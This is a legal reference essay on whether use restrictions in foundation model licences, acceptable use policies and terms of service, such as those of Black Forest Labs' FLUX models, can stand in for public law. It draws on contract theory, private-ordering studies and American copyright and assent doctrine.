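# Can Contractual Use Restrictions Substitute for Public Law? Standard-Form Contracts and Foundation Model Licences

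## Use restrictions in model contracts and the job a law does

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software and making pictures. Its developer cannot foresee all of these uses and objects to some of them, so developers attach use restrictions, which are terms in a contract or licence that forbid stated uses of the model or its output. Prohibited uses include weapons, fraud, covert surveillance, election interference and sexual images of real people. Many of these acts are also crimes or regulatory offences in some countries, so a developer's list can look like a short penal code. Whether it can also work like one matters to any legislature deciding what to regulate.

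Lawyers use "private ordering" to mean rules that private parties make and enforce themselves, through contract, property or custom, instead of relying on the state. Sports leagues and stock exchanges govern much of their members' conduct this way, but those members join deliberately and have a lot to lose if expelled. A model developer, by contrast, may have millions of users, most of whom never communicate with the company.

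### Where the model runs

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud provider controls. The user sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, but never receives a copy of the model. Every request passes through machines where the developer can log, filter or refuse it, and the developer can also close the user's account.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own hardware. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Because the model runs on the user's hardware, the developer cannot see requests or cut off access.

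Some companies offer one model family both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models to challenge Nano Banana* reports that the German start-up keeps the Pro and Flex versions of its FLUX.2 image generator on its own service and publishes the weights of the Dev version. In its model description *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs says it screens text prompts, uploaded images and finished images on the hosted Pro version. For the downloadable version, it supplies filters, and the licence requires users either to run them or to review the results by hand. The company says it may contact known deployers at random to check. Because the licence lets people pass copies on, there may be deployers the company doesn't know about and so can't check.

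### Four instruments

Use restrictions reach users through four kinds of document, and they often nest inside one another.

Terms of service are the general contract for a hosted product and cover accounts, payment, liability and conduct. In its *Website and FLUX Terms of Service*, Black Forest Labs forbids users to upload, request, generate or distribute intimate images of people who have not consented, and reserves the right to remove material or restrict access.

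An acceptable use policy is the detailed list of forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines it as a developer's policy that determines how people can or cannot use a foundation model. The list usually gets its legal force from another document that incorporates it. For example, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* make the usage policy part of the contract with businesses that build on the hosted models. Those businesses must also hold their own customers to terms at least as restrictive, an obligation lawyers call a flow-down clause. The bans can be very short. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, one entry reads in full: "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content".

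A public licence accompanies weights that anyone may download. It lets people copy, run and modify the model within limits. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* excludes commercial, military and surveillance purposes through field-of-use clauses, which restrict use by area of activity. It also forbids people to use the model "to generate unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material, or non-consensual intimate images". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone using the Llama 4 models to follow a separate acceptable use policy. A behavioural-use licence grants broad rights and bans a list of harmful uses. The main family of these licences, which many developers have adopted, comes from the volunteer initiative Responsible AI Licenses. Its licences also require any permitted derivative of the model to carry the same restrictions.

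Finally, a large customer may negotiate its own contract, which can loosen a ban as well as tighten it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI also grants exceptions to chosen partners case by case.

Except for the negotiated ones, these are standard-form contracts, which one side drafts and offers to everyone on the same terms. Accepting them takes little effort. A visitor to the download page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* accepts the licence by clicking "Agree", and the licence also treats downloading or using the model as agreement.

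### Rights against one person and rights against everyone

Under the rule of privity, a contract binds and benefits only its parties. If Ann promises Ben that she will not use his software for surveillance, Ben can sue her for breach if she does, but he cannot sue Carl, who promised nothing.

A property right binds everyone, whether or not they have agreed to it. The owner of a field can remove a trespasser without having dealt with him before, and the owner of a copyright can sue a stranger who copies the work.

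A licence draws on both contract and intellectual property law. The owner has a right to exclude people and gives up that right towards the licensee on certain conditions. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), who set out the case for behavioural-use licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, note that a breach can give rise to at least two claims, one for breach of contract and one for infringement of intellectual property. The difference matters when, for example, someone downloads a model, deletes the licence text and gives the weights to a friend. The friend has agreed to nothing, so the owner has no contract claim against him. The owner could still sue him for infringement, but only if copyright or a similar right protects the weights, which is uncertain.

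Black Forest Labs tries to close this gap through the terms of its licence, which forbids sublicensing. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence and state that the company itself grants the recipient's rights. Each recipient who takes the model on those terms then has a direct agreement with Black Forest Labs, which doesn't have to rely on a chain of promises between distributors. This works only if every distributor follows the instruction, including those with the most reason to ignore it.

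Privity also prevents the people a restriction protects from enforcing it. A person whose face appears in a forbidden image usually has no contract with the developer. Some legal systems let an outsider enforce a contract made for her benefit, as a third-party beneficiary, but the parties can try to rule this out, and Black Forest Labs does so expressly. She may have other claims against whoever made the image, perhaps for invasion of privacy, but those come from general law and would exist even if the licence did not mention intimate images.

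### Replacing law, filling a gap, supplementing law

People who recommend use restrictions as governance may be making any of three claims, and evidence that would settle one often does not settle the others.

The most ambitious claim is that restrictions replace law, so a legislature need not ban a harmful use that developers already forbid. This claim requires the private ban to do everything, or nearly everything, that a public ban would have done.

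A more modest claim is that use restrictions fill a gap until law arrives. Contractor and colleagues argue partly on this basis, noting that regulation lags behind technology and that government had not yet filled the vacuum around AI, whereas a developer can attach a licence immediately. This claim compares restrictions with no rule at all, a far easier standard to meet, and it no longer holds once a statute comes into force.

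The claim that restrictions supplement law is compatible with any amount of legislation. The same authors call licences a "complement to governmental legislation". They expect corporate lawyers, who already screen software licences before staff may use the software, to steer their employers away from forbidden uses without anyone having to sue. This mechanism is plausible for large firms with legal departments, but much less so for an individual acting out of malice.

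The developers' own wording fits the third claim best. OpenAI describes its rules as "no substitute for legal requirements", and Anthropic tells users that its requirements for high-risk uses do not replace local law. This wording offers only limited support for the claim, because both companies are reminding customers that following the policy does not excuse them from following the law, not taking a position on what legislatures should do.

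The wording of a ban also affects which claim it can support. Many restrictions borrow their content from public law, and a term that forbids only what is already illegal cannot fill a gap in that law. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has no specific entry for intimate images, so a user would have to find the ban in broader entries on illegal activity, sexual violence, harassment or impersonation without consent. The FLUX licence is ambiguous, since "unlawful content, including" intimate images could mean all such images or only those that local law forbids. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) avoids this ambiguity with a separate ban that applies whether or not local law forbids the images. It covers realistic sexual or intimate depictions of a real person without that person's verified, documented and informed consent.

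### Six tests for a substitute

To assess whether contracts can replace public law, we need to describe what a law does, and a recent European ban is a concrete example. On 8 July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the European Union's main statute on artificial intelligence. The amendment prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026.

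The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), treats providers and deployers differently. A provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to produce such images. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The Act covers providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are established (Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

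This reference uses six tests, each based on something a criminal or regulatory ban of this sort does that a contract would have to match. The tests were devised for this reference and have no official standing.

1. Binding force: a law binds people who never consented to it. A use restriction has to rest on an agreement, or on a property right, that a court will uphold.
2. Reach: a law applies to everyone within its scope, strangers to the developer included. A restriction would have to follow the model to people who obtained it second-hand, and to bind developers who would rather have no restriction.
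3. Detection: police and regulators can investigate, and can compel people to hand over evidence. Someone must likewise be able to find out that a user has broken a contract term, and must have a reason to look.
4. Remedy: breaking a law can bring a fine, a prison sentence or an order to stop. The consequences of breaking a contract would have to deter people to a similar degree, and ideally do something for the person harmed.
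5. Accountable authorship: a legislature makes law in public, and voters can remove its members. Developers, as Stanford CRFM wrote in a post also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), select the prohibited uses themselves.
6. Durability under pressure: the person whom a law restrains cannot waive it. The parties to a contract can amend it whenever both agree, so a restriction must survive a valuable customer who wants it gone and a developer who finds it inconvenient.

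The last two tests interact. OpenAI's change log lists fourteen revisions of its policy between February 2021 and October 2026, some adding bans and others relaxing procedures. Legislatures amend statutes too, but no company can amend one alone. Even the European ban has an exception for consent, but that consent must come from the person in the picture, whereas a developer grants the exceptions to its own policy.

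Public law may not fully pass these tests itself. Police ignore some offences, regulators run short of staff, and offenders abroad may be out of reach. The fair comparison is therefore with law as it operates in practice. A restriction that fails several of the tests can still be worth having on either of the more modest claims.

### One ban, two kinds of access

An example makes the tests easier to apply. A man copies a colleague's photograph from their employer's website and, without her knowledge or consent, asks an image model to produce a realistic nude picture of her. The model's developer forbids this use.

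Suppose first that he uses a hosted model such as FLUX.2 Pro. His request goes to the developer's computers, where filters examine his words, her photograph and the finished picture. If the filters work, he gets no picture. If a picture gets through and Black Forest Labs discovers it, the terms of service allow the company to remove it and restrict his access, and he may appeal by email. The company can act without proving anything to a judge, and Contractor and colleagues expected terminating service to be easier than going to court, which takes time and money. But he can still try another developer's service, and losing his account does not remove copies he has already sent to other people.

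Suppose that he downloads the weights of FLUX.2 Dev and runs them at home. The licence forbids the same act and obliges him to filter or review the output. He disables the filters, which is itself a breach, and makes the picture. His permission ends automatically on any breach, without notice from Black Forest Labs, and he must stop using the model. But the model still runs on his computer. To enforce the ban, the company would have to learn that the picture exists, trace it to him and to its own model, and bring a claim under Delaware law over an injury done to somebody else. His colleague may well be the first to find out, when the picture reaches someone she knows, but the licence gives her no right to enforce its terms.

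## Theories of standard-form contracts as private law-making

In the example of the faked nude picture, Black Forest Labs wrote the rule, the man accepted it with a click, and his colleague had no say in it. American legal scholars have debated since the 1940s whether a company that sets rules for thousands of strangers in this way is making contracts or law. Nearly all of them had in mind terms that leave the customer worse off, such as a waiver of the right to sue, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a ban on harmful use.

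### Companies as legislators

Friedrich Kessler, a German lawyer who emigrated to the United States in the Nazi period, made the classic case against standard-form contracts in *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943). A contract of adhesion is one that the weaker party can only accept or refuse as a whole. Kessler argued that freedom of contract, a doctrine suited to bargains between rough equals, let large firms "legislate in a substantially authoritarian manner" and impose "a new feudal order of their own making upon a host of vassals". Joerges, in *Demos vs. Ethnos in Private Law*, traces this language to German experience. German governments had tolerated cartels since the depression of 1873, the courts had expressly legalised them, and the Weimar Republic had failed to reconcile concentrated industry with democracy. Joerges also notes that Kessler paid little attention to what customers know.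 Kessler was worried about private power, whether or not any particular clause was unfair.

W. David Slawson's *Standard Form Contracts and Democratic Control of Lawmaking Power* (1971) compares standard forms to legislation and argues that an unread form gets no authority from the customer's consent, because the customer has not consented to anything in particular. Slawson concludes that courts should review forms roughly as they review an administrative agency's rules, and ask whether the firm can justify them by standards it did not set for itself.

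Todd Rakoff proposed a blunter rule in 1983. *The Law and Sociology of Boilerplate* (Rakoff 2006) restates it: courts should presume that "invisible" terms are unenforceable. A term is invisible if consumers neither bargain over it nor shop around for it, even in markets where they compare prices. If the firm could not show that such a term deserved enforcement, the court would apply the default rule, which is the rule the general law supplies when the parties have not agreed on another. Rakoff admits that this has never been the law. He also limited the theory to transactions in which the customer's main obligation is to pay money. It would therefore cover a paid subscription to a hosted model but not a free download of weights, where the user pays nothing and mainly promises to refrain from certain uses.

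In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin argues that calling an unread form an agreement debases the idea of consent on which contract law rests, which she calls "normative degradation". She also sees a "democratic degradation" when firms use mass-market forms to remove rights that a legislature has granted, such as the right to make fair use of a copyrighted work. She describes the result as replacing "the law of the state with the 'law' of the firm" (quoted in Stone, *A Democratic Conception of Consumer Contracts*, 2025). According to Ben-Shahar's critical review, *Regulation Through Boilerplate* (2014), Radin would have courts refuse to enforce such forms and apply the default rules instead, and would let customers sue for the loss of their basic legal rights. Ben-Shahar thinks her approach to intellectual property would make most mass-market restrictions on use unenforceable.

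Macneil (1984) put the difficulty in terms of liberal political theory, in which a rule may bind a person either because she agreed to it or because a democratic process produced it. No democratic process produces a standard form, and the claim that customers agreed to it is weak, because they do not read long forms and Macneil thought nobody could honestly say that they ought to.

### The defence of unread terms

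Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the US Uniform Commercial Code, conceded in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that customers do not agree to individual boilerplate clauses. In his view, they agree to the few terms they have bargained over and to the general type of transaction, and give "blanket assent" to any other terms on the form that are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the bargained terms. Radin denies that customers give even blanket assent. But if Llewellyn is right, it easily covers most bans on harmful use, since few people who sign up for an image generator would be surprised that they may not use it to make nude pictures of their colleagues.

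The economic defence justifies standard forms by their results rather than by consent. A firm that deals with everyone on the same terms saves the cost of negotiating, and a firm that limits its liability saves the cost of paying claims. Ben-Shahar argues that some of these savings reach customers through lower prices, as when travellers choose a cheaper, non-refundable ticket. If the law made generous terms compulsory, everyone would pay for them, but educated and wealthy customers would be the most likely to use them. Abolishing forms would not produce informed customers either. Someone who agrees in one sentence to buy a bicycle for $120 is also subject to many rules on warranties, damages and late delivery that the contract does not state, and probably knows none of them.

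The standard explanation of why a firm would write decent terms for people who never read them is the informed-minority argument, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made in 1979. A seller often cannot tell which buyers compare terms, so it offers the same form to all of them. If enough buyers compare, the seller has to satisfy them to keep their business, and the other buyers benefit too. The argument depends on enough buyers comparing terms, but Newman and Sawicki (2026) note in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that very few users of generative AI services read the terms.

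Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner offered another answer in 2006. They argued that a firm may keep harsh terms on paper so that it can resist unreasonable customers, while concern for its reputation leads it to treat reasonable ones generously. Rakoff replied that they had no model of how this market in reputation works. He argued that a firm will respond to how much damage a complainant can do to it, and that this has no reliable connection with how strong the complaint is.

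Even if the informed-minority argument is fully correct, competition produces only the terms that buyers want. The buyers most likely to study a use restriction are company lawyers checking whether it affects their business and people who hope to get round it. Neither group has much reason to choose a developer because its licence protects strangers. The woman in the photograph is not a buyer, so competition for customers will not make a developer take account of her.

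### Private rules that work without the state

Private rules can nevertheless be very effective. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes the New York diamond trade, in which dealers hand over valuable stones on credit, often on an oral promise, and rarely go to court. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agree to take their disputes to its arbitrators, who can fine, suspend or expel them. If a dealer fails to pay an award, the club posts his name and tells diamond exchanges in other countries, and he cannot trade if nobody trusts him. Many of the dealers also belonged to the same close religious community, so they were disgraced there as well.

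In *Order Without Law* (1991), Robert Ellickson reports that cattle ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, rarely sued over damage by straying cattle. The law on such damage differed from one part of the county to another, but neighbours largely ignored it. They followed an informal norm that owners should control their animals, and kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom a favour. If a rancher would not cooperate, neighbours gossiped about him, then threatened him, and sometimes harmed his cattle.

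Four conditions seem to matter most in these two cases. The table compares them with the position of a user unknown to the model's developer.

| Condition | Diamond dealers and ranchers | Anonymous model users |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | The same people trade or live side by side for years. | A user can switch to another provider, and someone who downloads weights may never deal with the developer again. |
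| Shared norms | Members largely agree on what counts as cheating or bad neighbourliness. | Most users may think a fake nude picture is wrong, but the ban is aimed at those who do not care. |
| Cheap detection | The injured person is part of the group and soon notices an unpaid debt or a cow in the garden. | A developer can monitor requests to a hosted model, but not the use of downloaded weights. The injured person is an outsider. |
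| Reputational sanctions | Bad conduct costs the offender trade and standing. | Other providers and the user's acquaintances need never hear of a closed account. |

Large business customers come closer to meeting these conditions. They are identifiable, buy repeatedly from a few suppliers, and have reputations to protect. If private ordering works anywhere in this field, it should work best with them. Contractor and colleagues expected this when they relied on corporate lawyers to steer firms away from forbidden uses. But even with a hosted model, the developer often cannot tell what a customer does with a picture afterwards.

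Ellickson warned that close-knit groups develop norms that serve their own members and may harm outsiders. This can happen even when all four conditions hold. Nineteenth-century whalers had workable rules for deciding who owned a harpooned whale, but none that stopped them from hunting too many. The diamond dealers' rules likewise protect the dealers themselves. A private ban on faked intimate images would have to protect people outside the group, and neither Bernstein's case nor Ellickson's shows private ordering doing that.

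### What Creative Commons could not do with licences

Some licences have had a community of this kind behind them. Programmers have long shared free software under the GNU General Public License, which obliges anyone who passes on a modified program to share it on the same terms. Elkin-Koren (2006), in *Exploring Creative Commons*, attributes the success of free software to a fairly uniform group of elite programmers with settled norms, who were willing to report violations. Likely violators were few, and most were companies that were easy to identify and monitor.

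Her main subject is Creative Commons, a more ambitious project. This non-profit organisation, founded in 2001, offers authors free standard licences for sharing their work. A photographer can let everyone copy a picture while requiring credit, forbidding commercial use or forbidding altered versions. A "ShareAlike" term, a kind of flow-down clause, requires anyone who adapts the work to release the result under the same licence. Elkin-Koren (2005) gave her full critique in *What Contracts Cannot Do*. She is sympathetic to the aim of wider sharing but sceptical about the method.

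Creative Commons accepted the copyright owner's right to exclude others and encouraged owners to use it generously, rather than begin by asking legislators to weaken copyright. The scheme depends on that right because people pass creative works on to others. If a licence bound only the first person who accepted it, the next person could sell the work freely, and a ban on commercial use would last only "a brief moment in the lifetime of a creative work", as Elkin-Koren writes. Copyright prevents this because it is a property right, which also binds people who never accepted the licence.

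Relying on property has side effects. Individuals who posted work online had seldom used licences, which were complicated and expensive, and many people assumed they could reuse such work non-commercially. Once licensing became easy, ordinary authors could restrict their work as well as share it, and might come to think of a snapshot or an email as an economic asset. Figures from about 2005, based on web links to the licences, suggested that many chose restrictions. A third of the links went to the licence that combines ShareAlike with a ban on commercial use, and nearly another third went to licences that forbid adaptations. Elkin-Koren warned that this counting method was seriously flawed. She also thought the variety of licences might make reuse harder, since people would have to find out which terms applied to each work.

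Elkin-Koren's objection about representation comes closer to the problem with model licences. Terms that pass with a work to later users affect people who had no part in choosing them. The public may want a schoolteacher to be free to use a poem in class, but the owner and the first licensee have no particular reason to agree on terms that allow it. Elkin-Koren concludes that markets cannot be relied on to set the rules for using information, because so many of the effects fall on third parties.

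She also points out that stronger legal backing for private terms "could work both ways". A rule that lets an author enforce a ShareAlike term against strangers may also let a software company enforce a ban on resale or on reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). The same problem arises with behavioural-use licences. Only a property right in the weights would bind strangers to a ban on intimate images, so people who want the ban to work have a reason to argue for such a right. But a developer who had that right could also use it to keep out competitors.

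The comparison is imperfect because Creative Commons wanted more people to use creative works, so restrictive licences counted as a failure, whereas restriction is the purpose of a ban on harmful use. Conditions have also changed since 2005. Rousse observes in *Open Licensing, Hidden Costs* that mass copyright litigation has subsided and that platforms' terms of service now largely shield users from claims by one another. If so, the private rules that mattered most came from companies that control a service, and a hosted model resembles such a service much more than downloadable weights do.

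### When the ban protects someone else

Helveston and Jacobs explain in *The Incoherent Role of Bargaining Power in Contract Law* that critics of standard forms usually suspect a powerful drafter of taking unfair advantage of weaker consumers. That concern does not fit a ban on fake intimate images, because the customer is the likely wrongdoer and the ban is meant to protect an outsider. A newer article, whose abstract appears on the blog of the consumer group Public Citizen, proposes enforcing "constructive" terms, which a transaction needs in order to work, but not "destructive" ones, which exist only to reduce consumers' default legal rights. The ban is neither, because an image generator works without it and it takes away none of the customer's rights against the seller.

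The complaint about consent loses most of its moral force here. A man who fakes a nude picture of his colleague can hardly say he was wronged because nobody pointed out the clause to him, but that does not settle whether a court will hold him to it.

Radin's remedy would sometimes do harm. A court that strikes out an arbitration clause restores the customer's right to sue, but if it strikes out a ban on intimate images, only general law applies, and if that law does not forbid such images, the user gains a freedom at his colleague's expense. Rakoff's approach is easier to adapt because it lets the developer justify the term. Most developers could justify this ban. They would find it harder to defend a vague clause, or one that forbids lawful but unpopular speech. The older objections apply in full to those clauses, because the customer loses something that the law allows.

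The economic defence of boilerplate is also weaker when terms affect outsiders. Ben-Shahar judges boilerplate by its effect on consumers and does not consider such terms. He complains that Radin's side lacks convincing victims, and his example is ProCD v. Zeidenberg, a 1996 US appeals court decision about a use restriction. Zeidenberg had bought a database of telephone listings for $150 under a licence for personal use, then sold access to it in competition with the company that had spent over $10 million compiling it. Ben-Shahar sees little harm in holding such a buyer to the fine print. But that restriction protected the seller's revenue. A woman whose colleague has used a model to fake a nude picture of her is a convincing victim, and she does not benefit from the lower price of his subscription.

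Kessler's objection still applies almost unchanged, since it concerned who holds power and not how well they use it. Neither the user nor the woman in the picture voted for the developer's rules, and neither a good purpose nor Stone's more moderate theory supplies the democratic authority that Macneil found missing. Stone argues that sellers owe their customers a duty to set terms in good faith, with fairness between the parties in mind, but the process must represent the contracting parties, not the public at large. A developer could satisfy that duty without considering people who appear in other people's pictures. The lack of a vote matters most where there is little public law. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, judged that private ordering was probably the most significant form of governance for foundation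 models at the time, although they would arguably prefer legislation.

The power to change terms unilaterally is at least as troubling in this setting. Newman and Sawicki studied the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time. Consumer advocates worry that a firm will use this power to impose harsher terms. An outsider has the opposite worry, that the firm will relax a ban that protected her. A customer who dislikes a change can cancel, but the outsider has no subscription to cancel, and nobody has a contractual duty to tell her that the ban has been removed.

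Self-interest also affects which uses a developer forbids. The ban on commercial use in the FLUX non-commercial licence, for instance, protects the company's sales. Even where a ban brings in no revenue, a developer has reason to forbid uses that would embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits. These are often, but not always, the uses that hurt people most. Rakoff's criticism of Bebchuk and Posner applies here too, since a developer's fear of bad publicity depends on who complains and how loudly. A famous singer whose face appears in a fake picture can cause the company a lot of trouble, but an office worker usually cannot. If the offending user is a large customer, the developer also has a financial reason to interpret its ban narrowly.

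## Legal analysis: whether the terms bind users and what right stands behind them

Suppose Black Forest Labs learns about the faked nude picture and sues the man who made it. He is about the easiest defendant for a developer to sue, because he downloaded the model from the company's own page and clicked "Agree". The company must still prove that the click made a contract and that his breach entitles it to a remedy, and he may reply that federal copyright law displaces the claim. To also sue for infringement, the company must own a right in the model.

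Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, apply these steps to American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They think most such terms would be hard to enforce in court. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had asked a court to enforce a "responsible use" term, which bans harmful use rather than competing or commercial use. They therefore argued from related cases, many of them about scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. Courts have since decided several more of these cases, and at least one of the new rulings is more favourable to contracts than they predicted.

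### Agreement by click, by notice and by silence

American courts classify online terms by what the user had to do. A clickwrap agreement requires the user to click a button or tick a box to agree, and courts generally enforce it. A browsewrap agreement puts the terms behind a link and treats use of the site as agreement, and courts generally do not enforce it. A sign-in wrap places a notice near a sign-up button that anyone who continues accepts the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put sign-in wraps "somewhere in the middle" and refused to hold a customer of a fitness-booking company to terms presented this way.

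Henderson and Lemley consider the bar for accepting online terms low. Most courts require only a conspicuous link to them. On their reading, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2024), a summary of the law that judges often consult, sets the bar even lower, so that a person accepts a site's terms merely by visiting it. Anthropic required new users of its Claude chatbot to accept its terms, and Meta and Stability AI did the same on their official download pages. Henderson and Lemley call ChatGPT's terms a sign-in wrap in their text but a browsewrap in the caption to a screenshot, which suggests that the line between the two is blurred.

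Assent becomes much more doubtful when someone uses a service without an account. Meta sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, for breach of contract after it scraped public pages on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public data while logged out, according to Proskauer (2024), the law firm that represented Bright Data. Walker (*Bright Data v Meta 2026*) reports that Meta then dropped its remaining claim and waived its right to appeal. OpenAI was in a similar position in October 2024, when it let people use a version of ChatGPT without logging in.

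A company could redraft its terms to cover visitors without accounts, but it would still have to show that those visitors agreed. When the social network X sued Bright Data over similar scraping, Bright Data argued that contract law "enforces agreements, not one-sided demands", and that a link at the bottom of a page was only a demand (motion quoted in Courthouse News). The judge decided X's contract claim on other grounds.

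In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, which Reddit had sued for scraping its users' posts to train Claude (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC*, 2026). She cited 100,000 alleged visits by bots (Rijo, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, 2026). But she was deciding which court should hear the case, on the basis of Reddit's allegations, so the state court that now has it may reconsider whether Anthropic assented to the agreement.

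The developer of an open-weight model does not always control the page where people find it. Users regularly re-upload copies with the licence altered or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may never agree to any terms. Developers can also be careless about showing their terms. Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI ran a page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face where visitors could use its image model without seeing any.

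### Unfair terms and vague ones

In the European Union, a consumer who clicked "Agree" has a further defence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that was not individually negotiated does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A ban on faking intimate images would almost certainly pass this test, since it takes away nothing the consumer could fairly expect to have. A clause that lets the developer rewrite its bans at will is more open to challenge, because the directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. The directive protects only consumers, but some member states, including Germany, also restrict unfair standard terms between businesses.

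Loose wording raises another doubt. Kate Downing, an American lawyer, has argued that some bans in the RAIL licences are too vague for a court to enforce. Mitchell, in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replies that contract law has no such rule. Courts strike down vague criminal statutes because a statute applies to people whether or not they accept it, and they ought to be able to tell what it forbids. For contracts there is a doctrine of indefiniteness, which destroys the entire agreement and which courts seldom use. Otherwise judges apply rules of construction to decide what an unclear term means, and only if all else fails do they read it against the side that drafted it. (European consumers are better off here, because the 1993 directive requires courts to prefer the reading most favourable to them.)

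Mitchell appears to be right about the doctrine. He adds that vagueness can serve the drafter, because a cautious company stays well away from the uncertain edges of a ban instead of paying lawyers to find them. He also writes that if a licence fails for indefiniteness, the work becomes unlicensed, as if there had never been any terms. With ordinary software, that leaves the user without permission to copy. But if nobody owns the weights of an AI model, the user never needed permission, so the failure of the licence frees him from its restrictions.

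### Copyright in output and weights

Under US law, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work, a rule the federal appeals court in Washington upheld in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. In guidance published in March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. When someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the model determines the rhymes and the words.

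People who put enough of their own work into the output can still obtain copyright. Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* describes a composite image, "A Single Piece of American Cheese", which the Copyright Office first rejected and then registered after its maker showed how he had controlled the placement of each piece. That copyright belongs to the user, not to the company behind the model, and most developers assign to users any rights the developers may have in the output. A developer therefore has almost no prospect of suing over output as a copyright owner.

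Whether copyright covers weights is less clear. Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to think it does not. First, an automated process sets billions of numbers, and the engineers who choose the data and the training method do not decide the value of any particular number. Second, weights are functional, because a computer uses them to turn an input into an output, and the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection.

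A developer's best reply is probably to compare weights with object code, the ones and zeros in which a computer runs a program. Courts have treated verbatim copying of object code as infringement since the 1980s, although hardly anyone can read it, and people who download a model also copy its weights verbatim. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. But they concede that developers have significant control over how a model behaves overall, and a court that put more emphasis on that control could find enough authorship.

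Two other arguments look weaker. One is that the weights are a compilation of the training data. Under *Feist v. Rural* (1991), US copyright protects a compilation only if its selection or arrangement is at least slightly creative, and scraping whatever is on the internet is not. Careful filtering might be creative enough, but the copyright would cover only the filtering choices. The other argument is that a developer could write a text, train the model to memorise it, and then claim that every copy of the weights contains the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this, because authors suing AI companies make much the same claim about their own books.

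European courts disagree about whether a model contains what it was trained on. An English judge found that the weights of Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce any of Getty Images' photographs, according to Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court treated song lyrics as embedded in an OpenAI model. Both claimants complained that their own works had been copied, and neither case settles whether a developer owns its weights. A developer relying on the memorised-text argument would need the Munich view, which would expose it to claims from everyone else whose work the model has memorised.

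Copyright probably does protect the software that loads and runs the weights. This helps developers very little, because that software is usually simple and users can run the same weights with someone else's software.

### Conditions and covenants

Even if a court recognised copyright in the weights, the developer would have to show that breaking a particular ban infringes that copyright. American law distinguishes a condition, which limits the permission, from a covenant, which is a separate promise. A user who ignores a condition copies without permission and therefore infringes, whereas breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

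In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a programmer had released software for controlling model railways under a free licence that required anyone who redistributed it to credit its source and describe any changes. A company took parts of the software and did neither. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that these requirements were conditions the programmer could enforce through copyright.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft while the player was away. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs. The Ninth Circuit held that this ban was a covenant, because breaching a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach is connected with one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The judges feared that a software company could otherwise turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making its licence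 conditional on users avoiding that conduct.

A ban on faking intimate images is much more like the ban on bots than like a duty to credit the author. Running a model copies its weights into the computer's memory, but running the game also made such a copy, so the copying does not distinguish the two bans. Licensors may therefore have only a contract claim for the bans that matter most in behavioural-use licences, rather than the contract and infringement claims that Contractor and colleagues described. Black Forest Labs may be able to avoid this result because its licence ends automatically on any breach, so a user who keeps running the model afterwards arguably has no permission at all. But that argument also requires copyright in the weights.

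### Three ways to read the preemption rule

A developer without a copyright must rely on its contract, and the user can then argue that copyright law preempts, or displaces, the contract claim. Congress left facts, ideas and works whose copyright has expired free for anyone to copy, and companies could undo that choice if their standard terms could forbid such copying. American judges therefore sometimes accept the preemption defence.

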